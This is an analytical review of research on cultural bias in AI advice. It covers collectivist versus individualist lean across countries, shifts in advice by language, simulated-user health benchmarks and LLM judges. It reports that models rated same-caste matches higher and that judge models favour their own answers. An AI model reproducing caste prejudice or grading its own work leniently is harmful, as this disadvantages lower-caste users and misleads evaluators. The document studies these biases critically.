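Telling the judges the user's country creates a further risk, since they might rate the same words as more collectivist if told the user is Indian. The Nigerian data provide an accidental check. The study used English for Nigeria, so a third of the "Nigerian" requests never mentioned the country and were identical to the American ones. The answers to these requests scored 4.17, against 4.23 for the American set. This is reassuring, because the country given to the judges made little difference, but the check covers only one country.

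The judges' separate scores for family and authority are harder to interpret because the instructions defined 1 as collectivist and 5 as individualist for every score. The average family score of about 2.8 might mean that the advice gave family slightly too little weight, which is how the paper mostly interprets it, or that the advice was slightly collectivist about family.

Three findings seem reasonably safe. The first is the general lean, because the advice scored well above 3 for every country except India. The models also responded to the country label. When the request was in English, adding "I am from India" brought the score to 3.05, compared with 4.23 for the request with no country. Naming China, Mexico or Japan brought it to 3.50, while naming Germany raised it to 4.40. (The language of the request had a smaller effect, which differed by model.)

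Finally, the advice depended heavily on the subject of the dilemma. Adding the anchors back to the gaps gives advice scores of about 4.3 for the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.1 for the manager. Workplace authority is therefore a real exception among the topics, but this doesn't show that models are more deferential than people, because the anchor for that topic is confidence in the government. Even without deference, an adviser who cared only about the writer's own interests might recommend caution, because in this dilemma speaking up could seriously damage the writer's career.

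Another study gives some support to the claim about Japan. In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had five older models play someone from each of 36 countries and choose between the individual and the group in 50 dilemmas. The models tended to give collectivist advice as Japanese and individualist advice as Americans, although the two countries have similar individualism scores in the Hofstede data the study used. The models were told to imagine being "proudly and thoroughly" from the country, which rather encourages stereotyping. Across all 36 countries, the share of individualist advice was only loosely related to the country's individualism score, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.46.

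### The case for following local norms

All these comparisons assume that advice should match the values of the user's country. Even if the anchors had been perfect and the gap for Nigeria really were +1.85, it would still be an open question whether Nigerians were getting bad advice.

One argument for taking local norms into account is that they affect what happens to a person who breaks them, so an adviser who ignores them gives a false picture of the options. Kharchenko and colleagues warn that advice at odds with a society's values can bring lasting community disapproval. Someone who relies on relatives for a home, childcare or a job can lose these as a result. Van Nuenen points out that advice to leave a partner assumes an income of one's own and somewhere else to go, but in many places a woman who leaves has neither.

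Advice that doesn't fit the culture can sometimes put people in physical danger. In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) note that marriages between people from opposite ends of India's caste hierarchy have often met with severe violence, including honour killings. Telling a couple in that position to "follow your heart" is reckless unless the advice also covers how to stay safe.

The other argument is that advice can misread what people care about. Many eldest children who stay near ageing parents do so because they want to be that kind of son or daughter, and an adviser who treats the parents as an obstacle to self-fulfilment has misunderstood the child. The usual assistant advice, with its talk of boundaries and self-worth, is no more neutral than other styles. When one relative gives individualist advice, others can contradict her, but a few models that hundreds of millions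 of people use for advice could shift a whole society's idea of what a reasonable person does, without anyone in that society having chosen this.

### The case against

People who ask for this kind of advice are often those whom the local norm doesn't suit. A woman under pressure to marry already knows what her family thinks. If a model repeats their view, she hears it again from a source that seems knowledgeable and impartial, when everyone else is already on their side. The model may also be the only adviser she can consult in secret. The national average includes the opinions of the people pressuring her, and it is hard to see why those should count again in the advice she receives.

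Some norms are also unjust, and a model can reproduce them accurately. Naik and colleagues gave five families of models real profiles from an Indian matrimonial website and varied the stated caste and income. The models rated each match from the point of view of a prospective bride or groom of a given caste. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Scores fell as the two castes were further apart in the traditional hierarchy, and dropped further for Dalits, whom that hierarchy places at the bottom.

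By the standard of cultural fit, this is a success. In a 2012 survey, only about 5% of Indian marriages were between people of different castes, and the models were asked about social acceptance and marital stability, which prejudice affects. But a matchmaking service that ranked candidates by these scores would show people of other castes less often, which would help preserve the norm. The couple at risk of violence needs to know about the prejudice, but that doesn't mean anyone's potential partners should be filtered by it.

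A model that adapts its advice to a user's country has to guess one person's values from those of millions of others, and its picture of those millions may be a stereotype, as with the simulated Black voters and blind customers. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues that aligning models by collecting ever more cultural data reduces culture to static stereotypes. A secular Nigerian who mentions where she lives, perhaps only to ask about local divorce law, could get more conservative advice as a result.

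The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, and neither supports matching the national average. The argument from consequences is a reason for an adviser to know the local norms and warn about the consequences of breaking them, but not to recommend obedience when the person understands those consequences and can bear them. The argument from what people care about is a reason to respect the user's own values, which the adviser can learn by asking or by reading what the user wrote.

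Relying on a country's average values is easiest to justify when a user reveals nothing except their country. The model then has to assume something, and Indian values are a better guess about an Indian user than American ones are. But some wrong guesses are more serious than others. A contented daughter can more easily ignore too much encouragement to live her own life than an unhappy daughter can ignore being told to obey.

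### How far people in one culture disagree

A country's average answer matters less when most people there don't share it, and people in many countries are far from agreement on marriage. Among the Americans in IHSN's counts, 18% call divorce always justifiable, 25% choose 5 on the ten-point scale and about 15% choose a lower number.

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) studied conflicts between personal wishes and local norms with a test called PACT. In one scenario, a dinner guest in India would like to start while the food is hot, but custom says to wait for the host. In another, a visitor to a Finnish sauna must decide whether to go in undressed, as is usual there. The only two options are to follow the norm or to allow the preference.

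The researchers recruited 200 people online in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant judged seven of 63 scenarios, some set in their own country and others in countries nearby or far away. For each scenario, they said what they would do themselves and what would be socially appropriate. The researchers measured agreement as the share of participants who chose the more popular option, so a split of 70 to 30 counts as 0.70.

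People agreed least with one another when judging their own country. They agreed more about places they knew less well, probably because they had only a simple idea of the local custom. This is a problem for anyone inferring a culture's norms from a large body of text, because outsiders wrote much of it, and they may agree with one another about India, for example, far more than Indians do.

Brazilians and Indians were also more willing to follow a preference themselves than to call it socially appropriate. Americans and South Africans leaned the other way, though the differences were modest overall. An adviser who relied on what Indians call socially appropriate would therefore somewhat overestimate how strictly they would behave themselves.

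The study is small, its scenarios are mostly about etiquette, and people recruited online and questioned in English are unlikely to be typical of India or Brazil. People who disagree about when to start eating may not disagree about arranged marriage. But *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found similar results for AI answers. It had people in five countries choose between responses that leaned traditional, secular or neither. People generally preferred the balanced responses, but in every country substantial numbers preferred the traditional ones and substantial numbers preferred the secular ones.

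Borah and colleagues also ran PACT on six models, most of them small. Mistral 7B nearly always chose the norm, even when everyone in the scenario preferred to ignore it, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.4-mini were the most willing to let people follow their preferences instead. But on the questions given to human participants, those two models still followed the norm more often than people did, which is the opposite of the lean in the ten-country study. Together with the cautious advice about the manager, this result suggests that models favour personal freedom in love and family life but are more conventional about manners and work.

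The models' advice was most tolerant of personal preferences in Western and Latin American settings, and least tolerant in much of Asia and the Middle East. It also allowed foreigners more freedom than locals. This is reasonable as etiquette, since hosts forgive a visitor's mistakes, but it would be unfortunate in an adviser, because an Indian woman who wanted to depart from an Indian custom would get less support than a tourist.

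None of the models reliably identified which norms are in dispute. The researchers tested whether a model's answers varied more across personas on the scenarios that divided people. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. A model whose answers reflect so little of people's disagreement is likely to present a contested custom as confidently as a settled one.

A user can correct that only if the model makes its assumption clear. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which describes a system that generates cultural norms to guide a model's advice, recommends presenting these norms as expectations of limited scope and letting users contest them or decline advice based on them. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), on a menstrual health chatbot for patriarchal settings such as Pakistan, goes further and recommends that the chatbot adopt local manners while "gently questioning harmful norms". A model advising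 the woman whose family is already planning the wedding could tell her what she may lose by refusing and who might support her, and ask what she wants before it recommends anything.

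## Advice that changes with the language of the question

The woman whose family is already planning her wedding might ask a model for advice in Hindi because she argues with her mother in it, or in English because she finds it easier to type. If this choice changes the advice, her language serves as a clue to her values, whether or not she meant it to.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

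Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, tested whether language alone would shift a model's answers on two scales that psychologists use to compare cultures. They gave the same psychological measures in Chinese and English to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu.

One scale is social orientation. Independent people act mainly on their own wishes and goals, while interdependent people give more weight to shared norms and good relations with others. In a meeting, an independent person voices an objection, while an interdependent person may keep quiet to preserve harmony. The other is cognitive style. Analytic thinkers rely on formal logic and explain behaviour by personal traits, while holistic thinkers rely more on context and intuition. When a colleague makes a mistake, an analytic thinker may blame the colleague, while a holistic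 thinker may blame the workload. According to MIT Sloan's press release on the study, *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), earlier research found Americans more independent and analytic, and Chinese people more interdependent and holistic.

Four tasks measured social orientation. In three of them the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", and in the fourth they chose between pairs of circles, where more overlap meant a closer tie between a person and their family or colleagues. Three more tasks measured cognitive style. The models rated whether personality or circumstances had caused someone's behaviour, judged logically valid arguments with absurd conclusions (cigarettes are made of plants, all things made of plants are healthy, so cigarettes are healthy), and estimated the chance of surprising changes, such as two fighting kindergarteners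 becoming lovers as adults. Each model completed every task 100 times in each language.

As the researchers had predicted, when asked in Chinese, both models chose circles with more overlap, blamed circumstances more, rejected more of the absurd arguments and expected more change. Two of the researchers called the effects "medium to large by behavioral science standards" (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*).

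Those standards may not suit this design. Psychologists usually measure the size of an effect as

d = (average in Chinese − average in English) / standard deviation of the answers

and call a d of 0.8 large. In a human study, the standard deviation shows how much people differ from one another. If it comes from 100 runs of one model on the same questions, it shows only how much the output varies from run to run, which can be very little. A shift of 0.18 points on a seven-point scale gives a d of 1.8 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.18 if it is 1. The 100 runs also can't show whether the effect would hold for other questions, and each task had only 4 to 12 of them.

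### Two slogans for one insurance company

The study also tested practical advice. Lu and colleagues asked GPT to help an insurance company choose between two slogans:

- "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance."
- "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance."

GPT favoured the first in English and leaned towards the second in Chinese. Suppose the insurer's London office asks GPT in English about a campaign in China, and its Shanghai office asks about the same campaign in Chinese. They could get opposite recommendations for the same customers. Each office would probably take the answer as a judgement about the market, when it partly reflects the language of the request.

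MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* advises companies to name the market in the prompt. When Lu and colleagues added "You are an average person born and living in China" to English prompts, GPT's answers to the psychological measures became closer to those it gave in Chinese. But the study measured what GPT recommended, not what customers bought, so it can't show that the family slogan would sell more insurance in China. The slogan might only fit a common idea of Chinese customers.

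### A reply with eight models

In *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang (2025) argue that the effect depends on the models and questions used. They tested eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 for each of four main experiments. They also required the models to give reasons for their answers.

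Averaged over the eight models, language made no significant difference in any of the four experiments. Seven of the 32 combinations of model and experiment did show a significant difference, when chance alone would produce one or two, but scores were higher in Chinese in four of these cases and lower in three. On the task about the causes of behaviour, Qwen's average rose by 0.57 points in Chinese, while GPT's and ERNIE's each fell by about 0.18. Because these changes went in opposite directions, the three models can't all have become more holistic in Chinese.

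But the new experiments are a weak test of the original claim. Sun and Wang replaced statements about loyalty to a group with questions such as how likely two people in conflict are to get on better in future, which measure optimism about change more than social orientation. Their sample prompt also tells the model not to assume anything about cultural background and to give a neutral rating if the scenario lacks detail, which could suppress the effect they were looking for. They also say they had models respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages for the task about the causes of behaviour. Lu and colleagues had already found that a cue like this makes English answers resemble Chinese ones.

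The original finding therefore holds for two models from 2023 and a small set of questions. The broader claim that using Chinese makes language models in general more interdependent and holistic now looks doubtful, because newer models' answers shifted in different directions or not at all. Sun and Wang did not repeat the slogan test, so that result has been neither confirmed nor refuted. They also object to treating models as if they had a culture, but the two pairs of researchers disagree less on this than it seems, since Lu and Zhang told Dolan that models only reproduce patterns in their training text.

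Rating scales may also miss differences that appear in longer answers. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) gave five small and medium-sized open models 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health and business, in six languages. The requests contained nothing about culture. After translating all the answers into English, they had another model assign each one to a culture, and it usually picked the one associated with the original language. That model had to choose among six cultures, one for each language, so even a small clue such as a local name could have determined its choice.

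Jain and Chopra also found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were worse than answers in English, so a user who switches to Hindi for advice that better fits their culture may get lower-quality advice.

### An adviser from Korea, in English or in Korean

Developers often want to know how a model will advise people in a language that nobody on the team reads. One shortcut is to test in English and tell the model it is a native speaker of the other language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested this shortcut with eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum and translated them into twelve languages.

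One question was about a boyfriend who answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 replied in Korean, the translated answer suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship, not to attack him. When it replied in English as a native Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility, and warned that otherwise "we're not solving anything".

To measure such differences, Won and Hu had the models choose one of three actions for each problem. Confrontation meant raising it directly with the person or an authority. Redirection meant a less direct route, such as mediation or compromise, and disengagement meant stepping back. The table gives the averages over all models and languages:

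| How the model received the question | Confrontation | Redirection |
|---|---|---|
| In English | 34.1% | 52.0% |
| In English, after translation into the other language and back | 35.4% | 50.3% |
| In English, with a native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% |
| In the other language, with an answer in English | 30.1% | 54.6% |
| In the other language, with an answer in that language | 28.8% | 57.6% |

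Using the other language throughout lowered confrontation by 5.3 points, while the persona lowered it by only 1.8, about a third as much. Translating the question and then back again didn't lower confrontation at all, so distortion in translation is probably not the cause. Most of the drop appeared when only the question was in the other language and the answer was in English. A persona may be unable to replace the language because it adds only one fact about the adviser to an English conversation, while a question in Korean makes the whole text resemble conversations between Koreans.

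The persona did preserve some differences between languages, since confrontation was often more common under the persona for languages where it was more common in native-language advice. But the persona's rates did not match the native-language rates. For Japanese, Korean and Chinese together, confrontation made up 28% of the persona's advice and 23% of the native-language advice.

The written advice also differed. The persona used more friendly and supportive words, but its advice was less concrete, less attentive to the relationship, and offered less practical help, such as planning what to say or preparing for the other person's reaction. On a combined score for such help, native-language advice was 0.54 standard deviations below the English advice, and the persona's was 0.98 below. People who asked in their own language therefore did get less practical help than English speakers, but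 the gap was smaller than the persona's results suggested.

A developer in London who tests a family-advice app for Korea by prompting the model in English with a Korean persona would be checking advice that no Korean user will receive. The team might tone down confrontational advice that is rarer in the Korean answers, or approve the warm wording without seeing what the Korean answers leave out. Applying the same correction to every model wouldn't solve this, because the gap varies by model. Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation 30.4% of the time with the English-language persona and 19.3% in the native languages, while two of Google's Gemma models chose it more often in the native languages, by less than a percentage point.

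Won and Hu did not ask native speakers what they would advise, so the Korean answers aren't necessarily better for Koreans. The questions also came from an English-language forum, whose users may have different problems from people in Seoul. The reason to test in Korean is that the app's users will read Korean.

### Opposite shifts in Claude and Gemini

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, the ten-country audit of advice on family, marriage and work, also compared requests in the local language with the same requests in English for eight of the countries, naming the country in both. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), using the local language shifted Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.144 points toward collectivism and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.139 points toward individualism. GPT-5.4's advice shifted 0.094 points toward individualism, which was not statistically significant.

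The shift averages only +0.03 across the three models, so the average alone would suggest that language doesn't matter. The individual shifts are also small, and the evidence for them is weak. With three models tested, a common correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below about 0.0167, which neither Claude (0.017) nor Gemini (0.034) meets. GPT-5.4's shift was two thirds as large as Gemini's, so the paper's description of GPT-5.4 as "language-agnostic" is too strong. It is safer not to assume that a local language makes advice more collectivist.

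Claude's result fits its behaviour in Won and Hu's study, where a newer version became much less confrontational in other languages. Both shifts are towards getting along with others, though avoiding confrontation isn't the same as collectivism.

The audit also included requests in the local language that didn't name the country, which show the effect of language alone. The average score was 4.23 for English requests that named no country. It fell to 3.15 when such requests were in Hindi, nearly as low as when English requests named India. It fell only to 3.95 in Mandarin and 4.05 in Spanish, while naming China or Mexico lowered it to about 3.5, whether the request was in English or the local language. Each figure averages just 30 answers to machine-translated requests. Even so, Hindi seems to work almost like a country label in these models, while Mandarin and Spanish do so only weakly.

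### What a user's language can signal

Language is good evidence of what a user can read, and sometimes of where they come from. Most people who write in Japanese have ties to Japan. Arabic and Spanish are much weaker evidence of a user's country, and English is almost no evidence. MIT Sloan's press release gives the example of Singapore and Malaysia, where many people use English although both societies are collectivist. A Malaysian who writes in English may get advice that reflects American text, and nothing in the request would reveal the mismatch.

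Even when a prompt names the country and is written in its language, a model may not know the local norms. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four leading models estimate how acceptable people in different societies find everyday behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations. They compared the estimates with a survey of 90 societies. In a smaller test covering 16 of them, switching from English to the survey's own language raised the average correlation across societies by only 0.04 to 0.12. Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but no model reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic. This agrees with the populist-news simulation, where native-language prompts made national differences less accurate.

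Bilingual people show most clearly why a language is not an identity. The woman planning how to refuse a marriage has the same values on the days when she writes in English. If she asks in both languages and gets different advice, the difference comes from the model. Many bilingual people also mix languages within a sentence, and then a model can misjudge even which language they would rather read. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, tested this with invented users whose earlier messages revealed how well they knew Korean and English. For native English speakers with limited Korean who asked a general question mostly in Korean, the small open model EXAONE 3.5 replied mainly in English, as the test required, only 2% of the time. It followed the language of the latest question and largely ignored the earlier messages. (The test's idea of a suitable reply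 is itself debatable, since only 71% of the choices made by real bilingual people agreed with it.)

Migrants may ask in the language of one country about a situation in another. A Korean nurse in Munich might ask in Korean whether to contradict a senior doctor. Her language suggests where she grew up, but the doctor's reaction will depend on the customs of a German hospital. In Won and Hu's study, advice in the East Asian languages favoured confrontation 23% of the time, compared with 34% in the Germanic languages, so advice in Korean might make her more cautious than she needs to be. If she then asks in German about a quarrel with her parents in Seoul, the advice may be too blunt for them. In both cases, good advice depends on where the disagreement is taking place and how she wants it to end, which can't be determined from her choice of language.

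## Health advice and the cultural cues it misses

A user's language is only one clue to what she values. Someone who has talked to a model for months may have mentioned that her father-in-law has the final say on medical decisions, or that she eats halal food. A good adviser would remember this when she asks about her diabetes. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users, personas that talk to a model as its customers would, to test whether models remember such details when giving advice. Its health benchmark, CCBench-Health, covers Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese culture.

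The five models tested rarely adapted their advice to a persona's customs. The researchers attribute this to a "Western default", which is plausible, but their scores don't establish it.

### How a persona gets its norms

The norms come from the health profiles in Mosaica, a database whose curators interview members of each community. Google's Gemini turned the profiles into 13 to 20 norms per culture and listed the values behind each norm. The researchers checked the results by hand. The norms cover practices, such as fasting during Ramadan, and communication, such as hesitating to ask questions.

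The researchers created ten personas per culture by deciding at random whether each one accepts a value (+1) or rejects it (−1). A persona's stance on a norm is the average over the values behind that norm:

stance = sum of the persona's +1s and −1s / number of values behind the norm

A persona follows the norm if its average is positive and avoids it if the average is negative. If the average is zero, the persona is neutral and the norm doesn't count towards the score. For example, an Afghan patient's reluctance to question a doctor rests on two values, respect for authority and a wish for politeness and harmony. A persona that accepts both values is reluctant to question the doctor, one that rejects both speaks up, and one that accepts only one is neutral.

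This is better than a country label because two Afghan personas can want opposite things. But the formula also links some customs too closely. Five of the 20 Chinese norms depend on one value, a belief in natural balance, so every Chinese persona that wants warm food when ill also avoids medical appointments on the 4th, 14th and 24th. Real people can easily do one without the other.

### How the dialogues hide the cues

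Each persona has a history of 18 conversations with an assistant, and GPT-5.2 wrote both sides. Fifteen begin with opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The other three begin with a health or lifestyle problem, such as always feeling tired.

The researchers instructed GPT-5.2 never to state the persona's background. A persona could mention a practice directly, such as eating halal food, but had to show a communication norm through its style. One persona keeps saying "yes" to show that it is listening, not that it agrees. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept greetings such as "Namaste". Some conversations, including one about grading, reveal nothing about the persona's background.

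Two people checked 50 of the conversations, looking for one norm in each. When the norm came up, they always agreed on whether the persona followed or avoided it, and GPT-5.2's check agreed with one of them 79% of the time and with the other 88%. So the cues are clear where they exist. But the score counts every norm a persona follows or avoids, even if it never comes up in the 18 conversations. This is a particular problem for avoided norms, because people rarely mention, for example, that they don't fast.

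### Scoring the answers

The 52 test questions come from two online health forums. For each norm that a persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation on how an answer should account for that norm. It then graded every answer against this checklist of recommendations, marking each item as met or not met.

The grading instructions include an example about medication during Ramadan. Advice to take the medicine after sunset because of the fast meets the recommendation, while advice that insists on the usual times does not. Advice to take it after the evening meal also passes, even though it never mentions fasting, so a model can pass by luck. In unclear cases, the grader should lean towards "not met".

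The follow rate is the share of items met for norms the persona follows, and the avoid rate is the share met for norms it avoids. The benchmark combines them in a harmonic mean:

score = 2 × follow rate × avoid rate / (follow rate + avoid rate)

With the earlier conversations in its prompt, GPT-5.2 had a follow rate of 6.5% and an avoid rate of 51.7%. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, 2 × 0.065 × 0.517 / 0.582 = 0.115, while an ordinary average would have been 0.291. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower rate, so a model can't get a good score by ignoring culture.

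GPT-5.2's results depended on what it knew about the persona:

| Information given to GPT-5.2 | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The health question only | 3.5% | 47.3% | 0.065 |
| The earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 0.115 |
| The conversations, with instructions to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.172 |
| A list of the persona's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 0.309 |

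(The paper gives 0.036 for the first row, but the two rates imply 0.065. The scores of the other four models without context are too low in the same way. The conversations therefore raised GPT-5.2's score by about three quarters and did not triple it.)

No other model did better with the conversations alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest follow rate when given the list, at only 26.7%. Qwen 3.5 often failed to produce an answer when given extra context, so its lowest scores reflect a technical breakdown. The paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its text as one of the five models but reports results for DeepSeek-R1 instead. Across the models, advice for Afghan personas scored lowest, averaging 0.088, and advice for Māori personas was the best adapted.

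### Western, or only generic?

Varadarajan and colleagues stress that models readily avoid non-Western norms but seldom follow them. They argue that this gap exists because the models' advice starts from Western assumptions.

The first row of the table undermines much of this argument. GPT-5.2 had an avoid rate of 47.3% even when given no information about the user, so that score can't show resistance to a stereotype about them. The score is high because leaving out a norm can count as success. For example, an ordinary answer that never mentions Ramadan suits a persona who doesn't fast. The researchers concede in their conclusion that models seem to resist stereotypes mainly because their usual answers contain few cultural markers.

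The change from the first row is a fairer measure of adaptation. The conversations raised the follow rate by 3.0 points and the avoid rate by 4.4, so GPT-5.2 responded weakly to both kinds of cue. The list of norms raised the follow rate by 18.7 points and the avoid rate by 3.6. Once the norms were explicit, GPT-5.2 adapted more to the customs a persona kept than to those it rejected, the reverse of the asymmetry the researchers describe.

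Two other models did worse with the list. The avoid rate fell from 38.2% to 27.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 39.7% to 25.5% for Meta's Llama. Perhaps a model is more likely to bring up fasting after reading that someone does not fast, though the study didn't test this.

The paper also found that the more norms a persona followed, the worse the models adapted to it overall. The researchers take this as a sign that models treat strongly traditional users as outliers, but it may only reflect each persona's mix of followed and avoided norms. If GPT-5.2 met 6.5% of the items for followed norms and 51.7% of those for avoided ones, regardless of the persona, then a persona that follows two norms and avoids eight would have 43% of its items met. One that follows eight and avoids two would have 16% met, even though the model treated both personas alike.

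To test whether the default is Western, the benchmark would need Western personas with norms of their own, such as an American who wants to hear every treatment option and decide alone. The default would be Western if models met such wishes without any cue, and merely generic if they missed these too. A Western default seems likely for questions about who decides, because models lean individualist in advice on family matters, but less obviously so for questions about diet or medication.

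The low follow rates are also hard to interpret because the benchmark has no doctors' scores for comparison. GPT-5.2 selected questions that it rated as relevant to over 90% of the norms, which seems generous. The Māori norms include saying a prayer before taking medicine, asking permission before discussing the head, and having body tissue such as the placenta returned. An answer about acne that covered all of this would be strange, and a sensible Māori doctor would probably leave most of it out.

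It also isn't always clear what following a norm should mean. One Chinese norm is to stop taking prescribed medicine once the symptoms ease. As with family advice, knowing the norm is a reason to discuss it, but not necessarily to go along with it. A good answer might explain why the patient should finish the course, but whether that answer passes depends on the recommendation GPT-5.2 wrote.

### One model as patient, examiner and candidate

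GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations and checklists, helped choose the questions and graded the answers. It was also one of the five models tested. If it misrepresents how a Nepali patient talks or what the patient wants, the same error can enter the cues, the checklist and the grade, and readers will not be able to detect it from the scores.

People can catch such mistakes, but the human check of the grading was small and its results were weak. Two annotators judged 50 answers and agreed with each other 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator 64% of the time and with the other 62%. Varadarajan and colleagues are too generous in calling the grading a "robust proxy" for human judgement. GPT-5.2 passed about 29% of the checklist items for its own answers when it had the conversations. If a grader and an annotator each passed 29% of items at random, they would agree about 59% of the time.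 The true chance level depends on how many items the annotators passed, but 62% to 64% may be only slightly above it.

The grader may also favour its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each one. To separate favouritism from quality, they compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.

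Checklists reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 too many on a medical benchmark with yes-or-no criteria. That figure is relative to the scores from a panel of models and allows for GPT-5's general strictness. Judges favoured themselves more on criteria about communication and global health, which are close to the subject of CCBench-Health. The Llama models showed no favouritism overall.

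With the conversations in the prompt, GPT-5.2 scored 0.115 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.109, so GPT-5.2's first place means little. Favouritism towards GPT-5.2 would have inflated its score, but it can't explain why all five models scored badly.

### Are simulated users like real ones?

A simulated user is used for testing, and researchers can check it by comparing its conversations with those of real users. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, including general and mental health, with conversations in which seven simulators pursued the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, playing a persona that fitted the task, wrote 2,102. Simulated users generally also revealed more about their relationships, past and plans, and expressed joy more often.

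GPT-5.2 also wrote the personas' side of the conversations in CCBench-Health, so the personas probably reveal more than real patients would. A model that misses their cues is likely to miss more with a real patient who types two short sentences.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, reached a similar conclusion about customer service. They compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulated customers were more cooperative and more alike than the people, and they tended to give all their details at the start. When the assistant made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas a person would have complained. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared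 with one another.

How reliable a simulated user is also depends on whom it stands for. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant's success rates on online shopping tasks when it worked with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and when it worked with a simulated user of no stated nationality. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap between the two rates, averaged over six levels of difficulty, was 13.0 percentage points for white speakers of standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and Black speakers of African American English. A company that tests its assistant only on simulated users would therefore be most mistaken about how well the assistant serves the last two groups.

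The simulated users were also too polite, using phrases such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. They asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people overall and 4.3% for Nigerians. Several norms in CCBench-Health involve a reluctance to ask questions, which a model that tends to ask too many may portray badly. However, GPT-5.2 had explicit instructions about each persona's norms, and the shopping simulators did not.

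### Health conversations from four countries

In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) avoided these problems by studying real users. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to February 2026, which included 15,555 conversations about health.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rated how likely each of ChatGPT's replies was to cause harm, how severe that harm would be and how adequate the safeguards were, then gave the reply an overall safety score from 1 to 7. Each conversation received the score of its lowest-scoring reply, and a score of 3 or less counted as high-risk. In a second round, Gemini also received a profile of the user, which another model had compiled from the user's earlier conversations. Profiles were available for 5,657 conversations, because the others had no earlier history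 that revealed anything relevant.

| Country | High-risk, all health conversations | High-risk, conversations with a profile: profile hidden | Same conversations: profile shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 21.5% | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 22.3% | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 20.6% | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 26.3% | 36.5% | 51.1% |

The profile raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points. This applies only to the conversations with a profile, which were riskier to begin with, so the rise can't be added to the figures in the first column. Across the four countries, about 26% of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk once Gemini had the profile. Far fewer went from high-risk to low-risk.

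An Indian user asked how to tone their muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises. The response scored 6 as general advice but 1 once the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine, because such exercises could cause a hernia. A Brazilian user got friendly advice on growing closer to a relative, and the score fell from 7 to 1 because the user had earlier described childhood abuse by that relative.

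These are failures to consider personal circumstances, not culture. A Swede with the same surgical history would be in the same danger. The study has no European or American users for comparison, so it can't show that ChatGPT's advice is worse in these four countries than elsewhere. Some facts are both cultural and medical, such as a diabetic user's plan to fast during Ramadan, and the profiles had a category for religion. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella break the rise down by subject, age and gender, not by the kind of fact that caused it, so it is unknown how much of the rise involves culture.

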